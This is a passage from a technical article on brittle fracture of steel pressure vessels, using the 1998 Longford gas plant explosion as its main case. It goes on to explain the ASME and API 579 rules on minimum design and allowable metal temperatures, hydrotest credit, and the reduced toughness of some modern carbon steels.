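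*Impact of the Esso Verdicts on Engineering Practice* (O'Meara, 2001) reports that in normal operation the rich oil entered GP905 at 60 °C and left at 100 °C, while the lean oil entered at 230 °C and left at 120 °C. Nobody expected the vessel to be colder than the surrounding air. But the rich oil started at −30 °C or below, and reached 60 °C only because lean oil had already warmed it in other exchangers. If the lean oil stopped flowing, all of that warming would stop.

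During the night before the accident, unusually large amounts of condensate, a liquid mixture of light hydrocarbons, collected in one of the absorber towers and probably spilled into the rich oil. The disturbance spread through the plant until, at about 8:20 am, the flow of lean oil fell too low and a protective switch stopped the booster pumps. A second set of pumps stopped soon after, and the operators could not get the oil circulating again. Cold liquid kept flowing from the absorbers, and within about five minutes it was probably pure condensate. In simulations for the Royal Commission, GP905 cooled to −20 °C within half an hour and −48 °C within an hour.

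Soon after 8:30 am an operator noticed ice on GP905 and on its neighbour, GP922, which had begun to leak. At about 11 am the supervisors decided to shut the plant down, but GP905 stayed under pressure. They then tried to stop the leak by restarting the flow of warm oil through GP922. One pump probably started at about 12:17, and some of its oil reached GP905. At about 12:25 the weld between the tube-plate and the channel at the east end cracked, and the channel burst.

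Spouge and Pitblado, in *Consequence modelling of the hydrocarbon fire at Longford, Australia, 25 September 1998*, estimate that about 10 tonnes of liquid escaped in roughly four seconds. The vapour drifted 170 metres to a group of gas-fired heaters, where it ignited after a minute or two and burned back to the exchanger. The fire lasted more than two days. Henzell (2018), in *20 years since the Longford explosion*, writes that Victoria had no gas for nine days and did not regain full supply until 19 days after the explosion. The two newer gas plants on the site were undamaged, but they could not send their condensate away for processing. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Longford, Victoria, September 1998* reports that 1.4 million households were affected and that the cost was about A$1.3 billion.

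### Very cold steel at an ordinary pressure

Nobody measured how cold the steel became. The chart recorder for GP905's temperature was not working, and O'Meara notes that the instrument did not register below zero. The usual figure of −48 °C comes from the Royal Commission's simulations. Spouge and Pitblado give −45 °C for the liquid inside, but say it may have been as cold as −65 °C. Marsh (2023), in *Deethaniser Reboiler Catastrophic Failure*, and the Lloyd's Market Association (2025) give −42 °C. At Esso's trial, the prosecution argued only that the vessel had cooled to below −30 °C.

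Sources also differ on the normal temperature. The Victorian Coroner and Marsh give about 100 °C, and Spouge and Pitblado give 176 °C. But an exchanger has no single running temperature, and both figures lie within the temperature range of the two oils.

These differences hardly affect the explanation. The Royal Commission's toughness tests found the steel predominantly brittle at −30 °C and fully brittle at −50 °C. The Victorian Coroner, following the Commission, treats the vessels as brittle below −27 °C. On any of the estimates, GP905 was brittle when it broke. O'Meara adds that GP905 was far below its minimum design temperature, but does not give that temperature.

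The pressure, by contrast, was normal or slightly lower. Spouge and Pitblado estimated it at 24 bar above atmospheric, with a possible range of 22 to 28, compared with 28 in normal operation. The prosecution described it as normal. The vessel was not overpressurised, so a relief valve would not have opened. The Royal Commission concluded that the internal pressure was not enough to break the exchanger, even with the metal at −48 °C and weld defects as large as those it found, so something else must have added stress.

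### Stress from uneven heating

The returning oil caused the extra stress. Metal expands as it warms, and if colder metal next to it resists the expansion, both are put under stress. In a steel bar that cannot lengthen, each degree of warming produces about 2.4 megapascals of stress. At Longford the oil warmed the shell and the tube-plate while the channel beyond them was still full of cold condensate. The channel did not expand with the tube-plate, which strained the weld between them.

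The Royal Commission estimated that a temperature difference of about 20 °C would have been enough to cause the failure. The simple calculation for a bar gives a stress of about 50 megapascals for that difference, although the true stress at a joint depends on its shape. Denham, in *Handle with Care*, puts the returning oil at more than 200 °C, whereas the Victorian Coroner calls it "warm" in some places and "hot" in others. Even fairly cool oil could have produced a difference of 20 °C in metal that started at −48 °C.

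GP905 had probably withstood larger temperature differences every day. In normal running, the lean oil entered the shell at the east end at 230 °C, and the rich oil left through the east channel at 100 °C. The metal temperatures would have differed less than the oil temperatures, but the weld must have regularly undergone some uneven heating. On the day of the accident, the stressed metal was also brittle. Warming restores steel's toughness, but the heat reached the shell first, and the channel was still cold when the stress rose.

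The exchanger had in effect just passed a pressure test at −48 °C, because it had held close to its working pressure at that temperature from about 9:30 am until the pump started. This was good evidence that pressure alone would not make any of its defects spread in steel that cold, and the Commission's calculations are consistent with this. But it didn't show what would happen when one part of the vessel warmed before another.

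Warm prestress may have helped the exchanger to last that long. GP905 had been under full pressure while hot, then cooled while the pressure stayed level or fell slightly. The effect is strongest on this path, but the returning oil then caused the kind of late rise in load that Bolinder and colleagues warned about. It is impossible to say whether the weld had gained much from its years of hot service without knowing how far the metal at the defect had yielded.

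### The defect from 1969

The fracture began at a weld defect that Henzell dates to the exchanger's original construction in 1969. If so, the exchanger survived any pressure test the makers carried out and then 29 years of service with the defect in place. Neither would have shown that the exchanger was safe at −48 °C. Years of running at 100 °C or more are little evidence of how small cracks will behave in the cold, and the same was true of the Ashland tank's hot storage at Cleveland.

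A hydrotest would have been a stricter check than hot service, but Chell and colleagues pointed out that it applies only pressure. The vessel and the water are at the same temperature, so there is almost no stress from uneven heating.

The coverage condition gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose the makers tested GP905 in water at 20 °C, at 1.5 times its working pressure, and that its steel had a master-curve T0 of 0 °C. These figures are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out residual stress. The table shows the lowest metal temperature at which passing this test would cover service at 24 bar, for increasing levels of stress from uneven heating.

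| Stress added by uneven heating, as a share of the stress from pressure | Toughness the steel must keep | Coldest service covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57% of its test value | −23 °C |
| 25% | 71% | −4 °C |
| 50% | 86% | 9 °C |
| 75% | 100% | 20 °C |

At −48 °C this steel would have only 44% of the toughness it had during the pressure test, so the test result would not cover the cold exchanger even before the oil returned. Once heating adds three-quarters as much stress as the pressure does, the total equals the stress in the test, and the result covers only metal at least as warm as the test water.

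Raising the test pressure would not fully solve the problem, because uneven heating can stress parts of a vessel that pressure hardly loads. Designers have to calculate thermal stress separately, and operators have to limit it. A chilled vessel is much safer if the crew releases the pressure first and then warms the vessel slowly and evenly. If the pressure at Longford had been released before the weld cracked, the channel would probably not have burst, and far less liquid would have escaped.

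### Why nobody recognised the danger

The exchanger's designers had assumed that it would never get colder than the surrounding air. This was true while the plant ran normally or stood idle, but not when the hot flow stopped and the cold flow continued. To find the coldest condition for a vessel like this, an engineer has to consider the loss of each heat source in turn and work out how cold the metal could get before anyone stops the cold stream. That temperature may be far below the minimum design metal temperature that normal operation would suggest.

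A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is a systematic way of asking such questions. A team goes through a plant section by section, using prompts such as "no flow" and "low temperature", and works out the consequences of each deviation. Esso had done these studies on its newer gas plants. It budgeted for one on Gas Plant 1 every year from 1995 to 1998 but never did it. The Royal Commission thought it "inconceivable" that a study would have missed the factors behind the accident. An internal report by Exxon, Esso's parent company, found only that a detailed study might have identified the hazard, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Exxon* (1999).

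At the trial, an expert witness for Esso argued that the results of a HAZOP depend on the people in the room and that nobody can guarantee them. O'Meara calls this plausible but somewhat academic, since the jury convicted Esso anyway. A 1997 hazard study of changes to a condensate line at the plant gives the argument some weight. The team identified that condensate could spill into the rich oil, but dismissed this as insignificant and did not examine the effect on vessels such as GP905. Still, a team studying the whole plant would have had to ask what happened if the lean oil stopped, and a competent team could hardly have answered without mentioning the cold.

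Without such a study, the people on site had little guidance. Neither their training nor the current operating procedures covered the loss of lean oil. An old manual, no longer in use, included an instruction to shut down the absorbers if the oil stopped, but did not explain the danger. Esso had moved its plant engineers to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away, in the early 1990s. The ice showed that the pipework was below zero, but ice looks much the same at −5 °C as at −48 °C. The obvious problem was the leak from GP922, and warming the metal seemed a sensible way to close it.

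The trial judge said that only one man had known of the danger, a maintenance fitter who had learned about it in the navy. He saw the state of the equipment and cycled away just before the explosion. But according to evidence in the Victorian Coroner's findings, a production coordinator also knew that an impact could cause brittle fracture in very cold metal. In the last few minutes he was trying to divert the oil around GP905, but the control room misheard his first instruction.

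According to the Royal Commission, restarting the pumps within a reasonable time would probably have prevented the accident. By noon, restarting them was dangerous unless someone first released the pressure. This change made the situation harder to judge. The Commission thought the operators should have shut off the flow from the absorbers as soon as the pumps failed to restart.

A milder upset on 28 August, four weeks earlier, could have served as a warning. The plant also lost its lean oil then, but less cold liquid was flowing, the heaters stayed on and the crew shut the plant down in an orderly way. The vessels did not cool below −27 °C, and nobody reported the incident. The incident had shown that hot vessels could become very cold quickly, which was the information missing at the plant. The vessels' survival did not show that they could withstand a longer and colder upset.

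### Cooling by evaporation

The condensate reached GP905 colder than it had left the absorber. At about 8 am the absorber was at −26 °C, about 20 °C warmer than the simulated temperature of the exchanger roughly an hour later. Evaporation probably accounts for much of the difference, because the absorbers ran at more than twice the pressure of GP905 and part of the condensate boiled when its pressure dropped. Spouge and Pitblado estimate that methane made up 54% of the molecules in the absorber condensate but only 18% after some of the methane had boiled off.

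Engineers call this effect auto-refrigeration. A liquefied gas stays liquid only while the pressure on it is at least as high as its vapour pressure, which falls as the liquid cools. If an open valve or a leaking pipe lowers the pressure below the vapour pressure, the liquid boils. Boiling cools the remaining liquid and the vessel wall, and it continues until the vapour pressure has fallen to the new pressure. Propane at 20 °C, for example, needs a pressure of about 7 bar above atmospheric to stay liquid. If an operator vents it to the air, it cools to −42 °C, and about a third of it evaporates as it cools. This can happen even on a hot day, in a vessel with no refrigeration equipment.

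When a propane vessel is vented, its pressure is almost gone by the time the steel is coldest. The danger comes afterwards, if someone repressurises the vessel with gas or liquid from elsewhere before the wall has warmed. Lighter mixtures are more hazardous because they are still under considerable pressure when very cold. By Spouge and Pitblado's figures, the condensate at Longford had a vapour pressure of about 57 bar above atmospheric at 13 °C and about 21 bar at −45 °C. These figures are approximate because they treat the mixture as a single substance, but they show that a vessel of condensate could cool to −45 °C and still hold most of GP905's normal pressure.

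A small leak can be worse than deliberate venting because the escaping liquid boils at the hole and chills the metal around it, while the rest of the vessel stays warm and at full pressure. The steel near the hole is then brittle, under pressure and unevenly cooled. The ammonia tank in South Africa apparently failed after a leak of this kind, and assessments of older vessels that hold liquefied gas now have to allow for such cooling.

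## The ASME rules on minimum metal temperature and test temperature

Section VIII, Division 1 of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code covers most ordinary pressure vessels. Until 1987, it allowed designers to use carbon steel at temperatures down to −20 °F (−29 °C) without testing its toughness, regardless of wall thickness or steel quality. Yet the Fawley oil tanks, the Wolverhampton converter and the Ashland tank all broke above this limit, when their steel was close to freezing or slightly above it.

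Industry-wide concern about brittle fracture led ASME to revise the rules in its 1987 addenda, according to Prueter (2023) in *Damage Control*. For a plate one inch (25 mm) thick in the poorest class of steel, the coldest temperature allowed without a toughness test rose from −20 °F to 68 °F (20 °C). Many vessels predate the change, and Prueter notes that most of the pressure equipment in today's plants had no formal assessment for brittle fracture at the design stage.

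### Choosing the minimum design metal temperature

Under the 1987 rules, each vessel has a minimum design metal temperature (MDMT), the coldest the metal may be while the vessel is at its maximum allowable working pressure. The maker stamps both values on the nameplate. The designer has to consider the lowest operating temperature, the weather, and any other source of cooling. Benac and colleagues point out that the code now also accounts for process upsets and auto-refrigeration.

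A designer of the Longford exchanger who allowed for the loss of hot oil would have set the MDMT at about −48 °C and had to buy steel of proven toughness at that temperature. The rule works only if somebody identifies the upset, and it does not cover stress from uneven heating.

A vessel can have more than one MDMT, each paired with a pressure. A propane vessel is coldest when its pressure is almost gone, so the designer can specify a fairly mild MDMT at full pressure and a much colder one at low pressure. This does not help with a lighter mixture like the Longford condensate.

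### From steel and thickness to an exempt temperature

Paragraph UCS-66 of Division 1 sets out when a carbon or low-alloy steel needs Charpy tests. The designer first assigns the steel to one of four curves, from A for the least tough steels to D for the toughest. The curve depends on the steel's specification and on how the mill treated it. SA-516 Grade 70, a common plate for vessels, belongs on Curve B as it comes from the rolls. If the mill normalises the plate by reheating it to around 900 °C and letting it cool in air, the grain becomes finer and the plate moves to Curve D.

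The designer then finds the governing thickness of each welded joint. Where two plates meet edge to edge, it is the thickness of the thicker plate. At a corner or overlapping joint, it is the thickness of the thinner part, though for a flat end or a tube-plate it is at least a quarter of the flat part's thickness. The joint with the highest minimum temperature sets the limit for the vessel. If the governing thickness exceeds 4 inches (about 100 mm), the steel needs Charpy tests for any MDMT below 120 °F (49 °C). The Wolverhampton converter's 150 mm wall would have been well over that thickness.

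The designer then reads the exempt temperature from the curve, or from the code's table of the same values. If the MDMT is at or above that temperature, the material needs no Charpy test. The table below gives an example for one-inch-thick SA-516 Grade 70 plate, starting from the code's values.

| SA-516 Grade 70, one inch (25 mm) thick | As rolled (Curve B) | Normalised (Curve D) |
|---|---|---|
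| Exempt temperature at full design stress | 31 °F (−1 °C) | −30 °F (−34 °C) |
| Exempt temperature at 80% of design stress | 11 °F (−12 °C) | −50 °F (−46 °C) |
| Lowest recommended hydrotest temperature, for a vessel whose MDMT is the value in the first row | 61 °F (16 °C) | 0 °F (−18 °C) |

Normalising lowers the exempt temperature by 61 °F (34 °C), although the two plates have the same specified composition and strength. The welds may still be brittle, however, as one was in the Wolverhampton converter. Coggle's diagram *Impact testing, UCS-66*, which reproduces much of the paragraph's wording, includes a clause on welded parts made from steel on Curve C or D. Their MDMT can be no colder than −20 °F unless they also meet a separate rule on weld toughness.

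The second row of the table uses the reduction for low stress. If a wall is thicker than the pressure requires, the stress in it is below the design stress, and each 1% reduction in stress lowers the exempt temperature by 1 °F, up to 40 °F. Beyond that, the exempt temperature falls faster. At 35% of the design stress or less, the steel is exempt down to −155 °F (about −104 °C), so an almost empty propane vessel can be acceptable when very cold.

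The worked example in "What a passed test proves at another temperature" gives a rough check on this allowance. It has a pressure stress of 160 MPa and a residual stress of 100 MPa, so cutting the pressure stress by 20% lowers the total by only 12%. Starting from 20 °C, the steel could then be about 12 °C colder with the same critical crack size, which is close to the code's 20 °F (11 °C). Without residual stress, the same cut would allow the steel to be about 21 °C colder. The code's figure therefore seems sensible for a welded vessel and cautious for one with little residual stress.

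If the MDMT is still colder than the exempt temperature, the steel needs Charpy tests at the MDMT or below. The required energy rises with thickness and strength, from a traditional baseline of about 15 foot-pounds (20 joules). The samples must go through the same heat treatments as the vessel, which guards against the kind of mismatch found in the Oulu coolers. The curves don't cover some steels. Coggle's text requires Charpy tests for steels with a specified yield strength above 65 ksi (450 megapascals), whatever their thickness. It also exempts material up to 2.5 mm thick down to −55 °F (−48 °C).

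The Ashland tank was covered by a different standard, but its steel arrived without documents, so it would have fallen under Curve A in the ASME rules. For a 22 mm wall, that curve gives an exempt temperature of 61 °F (16 °C), the same as the nil-ductility temperature that NBS measured in the bottom ring. The wall was at about 0 °C when it broke.

### The reference crack behind the curves

The curves are based on fracture mechanics and assume a crack size, stress and loading speed. ASME's usual reference crack is a surface crack with a depth of one quarter of the wall thickness and a length of six times its depth. The stress includes the design stress, which for these steels is at most two-thirds of the yield strength. The exempt temperature is the one at which steel on a given curve should be tough enough to keep this crack from running.

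The depth of the reference crack is proportional to the wall thickness, so a thicker vessel needs tougher steel even at the same stress. Doubling the thickness raises the stress intensity by 41%. On Curve B, increasing the thickness from one inch to two raises the exempt temperature from 31 to 63 °F, a difference of about 18 °C.

Steel also resists crack growth less well when the load rises quickly. ASME's *Impact Testing Exemption Curves for Low Temperature Operation of Pressure Piping* (2009) derives the dynamic toughness (toughness under rapid loading) that the published curves imply, and calculates how the required Charpy energy changes across a roughly million-fold range of loading rates. By a common engineering correlation, a steel with a yield strength of 38 ksi (262 megapascals) needs to be nearly 90 °C warmer to be as tough under impact as it is under slow loading.

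Operators usually raise the pressure slowly, so a requirement based on dynamic toughness leaves a large margin. Shock loads, like the bursts of steam in the Amer tank, reduce that margin. So does a crack that is already moving when it reaches ordinary plate, as happened at Ashland.

In the worked example, the wall was 100 mm thick, so the reference crack is 25 mm deep. At the working pressure, with residual stress included, its stress intensity is 82 MPa√m, and the steel's toughness reaches that value only above about 24 °C. A designer applying the toughness rule would not allow full pressure in colder metal, even after a successful hydrotest. The hydrotest at 20 °C ruled out cracks deeper than about 16 mm, but only on the day of the test. The toughness rule assumes a deeper crack and still applies if that crack forms years later.

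### How Division 2 changed the calculation

Section VIII has a second set of rules, Division 2, for vessels that designers analyse in more detail and may stress more highly. New toughness rules were a major part of ASME's rewrite of Division 2 in the 2000s. *Technical Basis of Material Toughness Requirements* explains that the new rules use the fracture mechanics in Part 9 of API 579-1/ASME FFS-1, a standard for judging whether damaged equipment is fit for service. An engineer uses a failure assessment diagram to plot how close a crack is to running against how close the remaining metal is to yielding.

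The new rules are based on a Charpy energy of 20 foot-pounds (27 joules), in line with European practice. They also give credit for post-weld heat treatment, which is possible because Division 2 accounts explicitly for residual stress. A heat-treated vessel therefore has a lower exemption temperature than one left as welded.

The size of that credit is in dispute. Division 1 allows 30 °F (17 °C) for heat treatment that the code did not otherwise require. E2G's *Establishing Fracture Mechanics Based on Minimum Allowable Temperatures for Low-Temperature Applications*, which deals with piping, found that heat treatment could lower the permitted temperature by as much as 100 °F (56 °C). The worked example supports a reduction of about that size, because removing all the residual stress would lower the temperature at which the reference crack survives by 49 °C, from 24 °C to −25 °C. Real heat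 treatment, however, leaves some stress behind.

According to E2G, the 2014 edition of ASME's process piping code, B31.3, instead stopped requiring heat treatment for carbon steel walls over an inch thick, provided the welders preheat the steel to 200 °F (93 °C) and build up the weld in several passes. The code committee argued that the treatment reduces toughness. It may well do so, but in the worked example, removing the residual stress cuts the total stress on the crack by 38%, so heat treatment would do net harm only if it reduced toughness by more than 38%.

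### The 30 °F rule for hydrotests

Division 1 recommends that the metal be at least 30 °F (17 °C) above the MDMT during a hydrotest, though it need not be above 120 °F (49 °C). JOIFF's *Hydro test failures* (2002), an incident note from an industrial emergency-response organisation, contrasts this with a stricter rule for repaired vessels. The code of the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors required the metal to be at 60 °F (16 °C) or more, unless data on the steel's toughness justified a colder test.

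The ASME rules avoid the fault in the Wolverhampton specification, which allowed a hydrotest colder than the Charpy test. Under Division 1, any Charpy test takes place at or below the MDMT, and the hydrotest should be at least 17 °C above the MDMT. If the Charpy samples represent the steel, the vessel will be tougher during its hydrotest than the samples were during theirs.

The margin also compensates for the extra pressure in the test. Suppose the vessel in the worked example has an MDMT of 3 °C and the crew tests it 17 °C warmer, at 20 °C. The test pressure is 1.3 times the working pressure, the factor that Division 1 now uses. With residual stress included, the smallest crack that would break the vessel is about 16.2 mm deep in the test and 15.7 mm deep in service at 3 °C. The test is therefore no more dangerous to the vessel than service at full pressure at the MDMT.

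A pass at that temperature almost covers service at the MDMT. At 3 °C the steel has 83% of the toughness it had in the test. This meets the 77% required for coverage when only pressure is counted, but is just below the 84% required when residual stress is included. The gap between the test temperature and the MDMT is less than 2 °C too wide. Until the late 1990s, Division 1 required a test at 1.5 times the working pressure, which would have covered a gap of about 25 °C.

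In tougher steel, the same gap means a larger drop in toughness between test and service, because toughness rises faster with temperature in the upper part of the transition range. With the stresses in the worked example, passing the test covers service 17 °C colder only if the test temperature is at least 31 °C below the steel's T0. Few owners would want to fill a vessel with water and overload it when its steel is that brittle.

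The 17 °C is also only a minimum. The crew can test the vessel much warmer, and often has to. For the normalised plate in the table, with an MDMT of −34 °C, the recommendation would allow a test at −18 °C, but plain water freezes at that temperature. If the crew tests at 15 °C instead, the test is 49 °C above the MDMT. If the steel has a T0 of −40 °C, its toughness at the MDMT would be only 47% of its toughness at the test temperature, so passing the test would provide almost no evidence about cracks in the coldest service.

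In that case the assurance comes from the steel itself, which would still have a toughness of about 108 MPa√m at −34 °C. With the stresses in the worked example, the small-crack formula gives a critical depth of about 44 mm, far more than the wall thickness. The formula is not accurate for cracks that large, but the result suggests a crack would go through the wall and leak before it ran. If somebody had put the wrong plate in the vessel, a warm hydrotest would be unlikely to reveal the mistake.

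### UG-20(f), the exemption that survived

Part of the old −20 °F limit remained after 1987. Paragraph UG-20(f) of Division 1 still exempts ordinary carbon steels down to that temperature if the wall is no thicker than half an inch (13 mm) for steel on Curve A, or one inch (25 mm) for steel on the other curves. The maker must also hydrotest the vessel, and neither shock loads nor repeated loading may be a controlling factor in the design.

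The UG-20(f) exemption makes a large difference for thin vessels. It exempts inch-thick plate on Curve B down to −20 °F, which is 28 °C colder than the UCS-66 limit of 31 °F. For half-inch plate on Curve A the difference is 29 °C.

Treating the hydrotest as an inspection for cracks cannot justify the extra 28 °C. If the crew tests at 15 °C and the vessel later operates at −29 °C, the gap is 44 °C. Even without residual stress, the coverage condition would hold over that gap only for steel with a T0 of about 80 °C or higher, which is far worse than the poor steel in the worked example. Any benefit from the test has to come from warm prestress, and that benefit is doubtful for steel on Curve A or B at 15 °C.

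The thinness of the wall is a better justification. In a wall 25 mm thick, the reference crack is only about 6 mm deep. With 100 MPa of residual stress, its stress intensity at working pressure is about 41 MPa√m, and even the poor steel in the worked example has a toughness of 49 MPa√m at −29 °C. Beside a weld that has not been heat treated, the residual stress can be as high as the yield strength, which would raise the stress intensity to about 66 MPa√m. To have that toughness at −29 °C, the steel would need a T0 of about 6 °C or lower. Both calculations use median toughness and slow loading, so a shock or an unusually brittle plate would make fracture more likely.

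In *Assessment of ASME VIII-1 UG-20(f) Using Fracture Mechanics* (2024), Finn, Hay and colleagues at ExxonMobil examined the exemption with the 2021 edition of API 579-1. They took account of warm prestress, since most vessels that use the exemption must have a hydrotest. They also allowed for constraint, the degree to which the surrounding metal stops the crack tip from yielding, and added up the risk along the whole crack front. They recommended changing the thickness limit for steel on Curve B, presumably to a lower one.

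Finn and colleagues made no recommendation on whether ASME should keep UG-20(f). They report that API 579 contained a similar provision in its 2000 and 2007 editions but dropped it in the 2016 edition. An engineer assessing an existing vessel can therefore no longer use this exemption, although the designer of a new one still can. There seems to be no good reason for this difference, because being new does not in itself make a vessel's steel tougher. Thin vessels' years of safe service support the exemption, though many of them may never have been at full pressure at −29 °C.

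### Steel that no longer fits its curve

Both exemptions assume that steel sold under a given specification is about as tough as it was when ASME drew the curves. In 2009, ASME's piping study suggested that modern steels might be tougher than that and might qualify for curves that allow lower temperatures. Within a few years, contractors found that some new carbon-steel pipe, fittings and flanges were much more brittle than the rules assumed.

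The welding engineer Walter Sperko warned contractors about the problem in a May 2016 bulletin. According to the publisher's notice, MCAA's *NCPWB Technical Bulletin Focuses on Failures in Seamless Carbon Steel Pipe* (2016), components had failed during hydrotests because certain mills had changed how they made steel over the previous five years. Sperko advised contractors to order steel with at least five times as much manganese as carbon and a grain size of 7 or finer (higher numbers mean smaller grains). He made an exception for piping tested at less than 20% of the maximum pressure the code allows, where the stress is low.

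Barry Messer of the engineering company Fluor had presented the same problem to the B31.3 committee that spring. Becht's *Reduced Toughness Properties of Some Modern Carbon Steels Create Brittle Fracture Risk*, written by a former chairman of that committee, explains the cause. Manganese makes steel stronger and tougher, but some mills had used less of it to save money. They restored the strength, but not the toughness, by adding small amounts of elements such as vanadium, niobium, titanium and boron. Of the impact-tested samples of A106 Grade B, a common pipe steel, 30% failed at 14 °F (−10 °C). The rules assumed that such pipe, with walls up to half an inch thick, would be tough enough at −20 °F (−29 °C).

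The steel usually complied with the codes. The specification for A105 flanges allows up to 0.35% carbon and as little as 0.6% manganese, a manganese-to-carbon ratio of only 1.7. Chemical Engineering's *Letters to the Editor* reports Messer's observation that the suspect material met every chemical and mechanical requirement in its specifications. Those requirements did not include a Charpy test, because the codes had exempted the steel based on how earlier batches behaved.

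*Avoiding Risks of New Brittle Fracture Susceptibility in Carbon Steel Pipe* (2018) reports Charpy energies of 3 to 7 joules at −10 to −29 °C, at most about a third of the traditional 20 joules. It adds that failures were beginning to appear in service as well as in hydrotests. According to an article in The Fabricator, some A105 flanges and some A106 pipe less than half an inch thick proved unfit for any MDMT below 68 °F (20 °C).

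This also undermines the 30 °F rule, which requires a test temperature at least 30 °F (17 °C) above the MDMT. A crew that trusts an MDMT of −29 °C may test at 10 °C and believe it has a margin of 39 °C. If the steel is fit only for 20 °C and above, the test should be at 37 °C or warmer. The hydrotests that broke these components did reveal the problem before the piping held anything dangerous, and tests in warmer water might not have.

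Becht lists several changes the code committees were considering. One was to move the affected steels from Curve B to Curve A. On the vessel code's version of Curve A, half-inch steel is still exempt from impact testing down to 32 °F (0 °C), which would be too cold for the worst material in The Fabricator's article. A minimum ratio of manganese to carbon would address the cause directly, but it would be enough only if the present explanation is complete. The most reliable option is to remove the exemption and impact-test the steel. Becht says that Europe avoided the problem by always requiring impact tests on these materials, and warns that steel with poor toughness will therefore tend to go to markets such as the United States.

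The wording of UCS-66 that Coggle reproduces restricts flanges by how they were made. Standard flanges made to fine-grain practice and heat-treated are exempt down to −20 °F, but those left as forged are exempt only down to 0 °F (−18 °C). The clause covers grain size and heat treatment but not the ratio of manganese to carbon, which also affects toughness.

ASME (2025) published the current edition of Division 1 on 1 July 2025. *What's New for 2025 in ASME Section VIII?*, a preview by Roberts, the chair of the responsible committee, concentrates on flange design, analysis methods and the scope of each division. CEI's *What's New in ASME Section VIII 2025* gives a longer list, in which the only item on MDMT exemptions is a renumbered paragraph in the rules for stainless and other high-alloy steels. Neither mentions a change to the UCS-66 curves, to UG-20(f) or to the recommended test temperature,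 so a designer with an inch-thick Curve B plate can apparently still choose between exempt temperatures of 31 °F and −20 °F.

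## Rules for ageing vessels and nuclear reactors

The minimum design metal temperature on a vessel's nameplate is based on what the designer knew when the vessel was new. Decades later, the owner may have repaired the vessel, changed the process or discovered that a process upset could chill it. In a nuclear reactor, the steel also becomes more brittle. Refineries and chemical plants recalculate the limit with API 579-1/ASME FFS-1, the joint fitness-for-service standard of the American Petroleum Institute (API) and ASME. Operators of US power reactors follow Appendix G of the federal regulation 10 CFR 50.

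### The minimum allowable temperature

Part 3 of the API standard covers brittle fracture. It sets a minimum allowable temperature (MAT). Garic (2022), in *FFS Forum*, describes this as the coldest metal temperature permitted for a given material and thickness. An engineer compares the MAT with the critical exposure temperature, which is the lowest temperature the metal could reach in operation, in an upset or because of the weather. Macejko and Dux, in *Proactive FFS*, add that the part with the warmest MAT sets the limit for the whole vessel.

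The standard has three levels of assessment. A paper attached to E2G's *Petition for Modifications to Title 8, Chapter 4, Subchapter 15, Article 18* (2021) explains that each level needs more information and skill than the one below and gives a less cautious answer. At Level 1, an inspector or plant engineer needs only the steel type and governing thickness to read the MAT from exemption curves like those for new vessels. At Level 2, an engineer can lower the MAT if the vessel runs below full pressure or has passed a suitable hydrotest. Level 3 is a full fracture-mechanics analysis by a specialist.

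Because lower pressure means less stress, engineers often plot the minimum allowable temperature (MAT) against pressure. During a start-up, operators keep the pressure low until the metal is warm enough for the next increase.

Benac and colleagues describe a gas separator from the early 1960s with a 33 mm thick wall and a maximum allowable working pressure of 34 MPa (340 bar). It ran at 26 MPa and −4 °C. The MAT curve showed a possible risk of brittle fracture even in normal operation, and a sudden loss of pressure could chill the line to about −33 °C. Nobody could find evidence of Charpy tests. The options were a Level 3 analysis, controls or alarms to keep the metal warm enough, or a new vessel.

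Another separator of the same age had heads 95 mm thick, yet it was acceptable at −33 °C. It was made of fine-grained A212 steel with guaranteed toughness at −46 °C. Ordinary A212 has often proved brittle in the cold. The thinner separator may also have been made of tough steel, but its owner had no documents to show it. Such documents are not always reliable, since the Oulu coolers had excellent certificates for steel that had cooled differently from the chambers.

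### Credit for a past hydrotest

If a vessel has no Charpy impact test results, a hydrotest on site may lower its MAT by an amount taken from a chart. This is how tr6, an engineer posting on a forum, reads the standard in *API 579 MAT & hydro test temperature*. The vessel tr6 describes was designed in 1967 for 66 °C, but auto-refrigeration had since become possible, and the boiling liquid could become colder than the vessel's MAT curve allowed.

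The physical basis for this credit is the coverage condition, so the credit grows as the operating pressure falls relative to the test pressure.

As an example, suppose the thinner gas separator's original hydrotest reached 51 MPa, 1.5 times the maximum working pressure, with the metal at 15 °C. Suppose also that the residual stress left after heat treatment is half the stress produced by full working pressure. The table shows the coldest temperature that passing this test would cover for a poor steel and a better one, calculated from the coverage condition and the master curve. These temperatures may differ from those on the standard's chart.

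| Pressure in service | Poor steel (T0 = 20 °C) | Better steel (T0 = −20 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| 34 MPa, the maximum | −9 °C | −4 °C |
| 26 MPa, normal operation | −26 °C | −16 °C |
| 17 MPa, half the maximum | −55 °C | −35 °C |

With either steel, the test would cover normal operation at −4 °C. At −33 °C, it would cover pressures up to about 23 MPa in the poor steel and 18 MPa in the better one. The limit is lower for the better steel because it loses more of its toughness between the test temperature and the service temperature, but it is still tougher at every temperature.

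This credit assumes that the vessel has not changed since the test. If its deepest crack had grown 50% deeper since the 1960s, the pass would cover normal operation only down to −6 °C in the poor steel and −2 °C in the better one. With the better steel, the pass would no longer cover the separator's normal temperature. A later weld repair could also invalidate the credit by adding residual stress or a hard zone that the test never loaded. The engineer also needs to know the metal's temperature during the test, but an old certificate may record only the pressure.

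A new hydrotest justifies a smaller reduction in the MAT than an old test run at a lower temperature. Benac and colleagues mention procedures that require the metal to be at least 17 °C above the MAT during a test, and tr6 raises the question of whether this applies to a test meant to lower the MAT. If it does, most of the benefit is lost. In the example, passing the test qualifies the vessel for full pressure at 19 to 24 °C below the test temperature, so a test run 17 °C above the existing MAT would lower it by only 2 to 7 °C. An owner therefore benefits most from a record of a test run at a temperature that crews would now consider too cold.

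### Screening rules that became stricter

API published the first edition of its standard in 2000. Later editions tightened or removed several of the simpler rules, including the provision similar to UG-20(f), which was removed in 2016. API/ASME's *Fitness-For-Service* (2021) lists further changes to Part 3.

The 2021 edition moves flanges of the common forged steel SA-105 to a less favourable exemption curve if they were made in 1989 or later. As-forged flanges move from curve B to A, and heat-treated flanges from C to B. The limit for standard as-forged flanges rises from −29 to −18 °C. Flanges made before 1989 keep the earlier limits. The committee chose the date partly because a 1996 report described a number of flange failures at the oil company Amoco over the previous five years. It also cites the 1998 failure of a flange installed in 1990, which led to a requirement for impact tests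 on all flanges in Europe.

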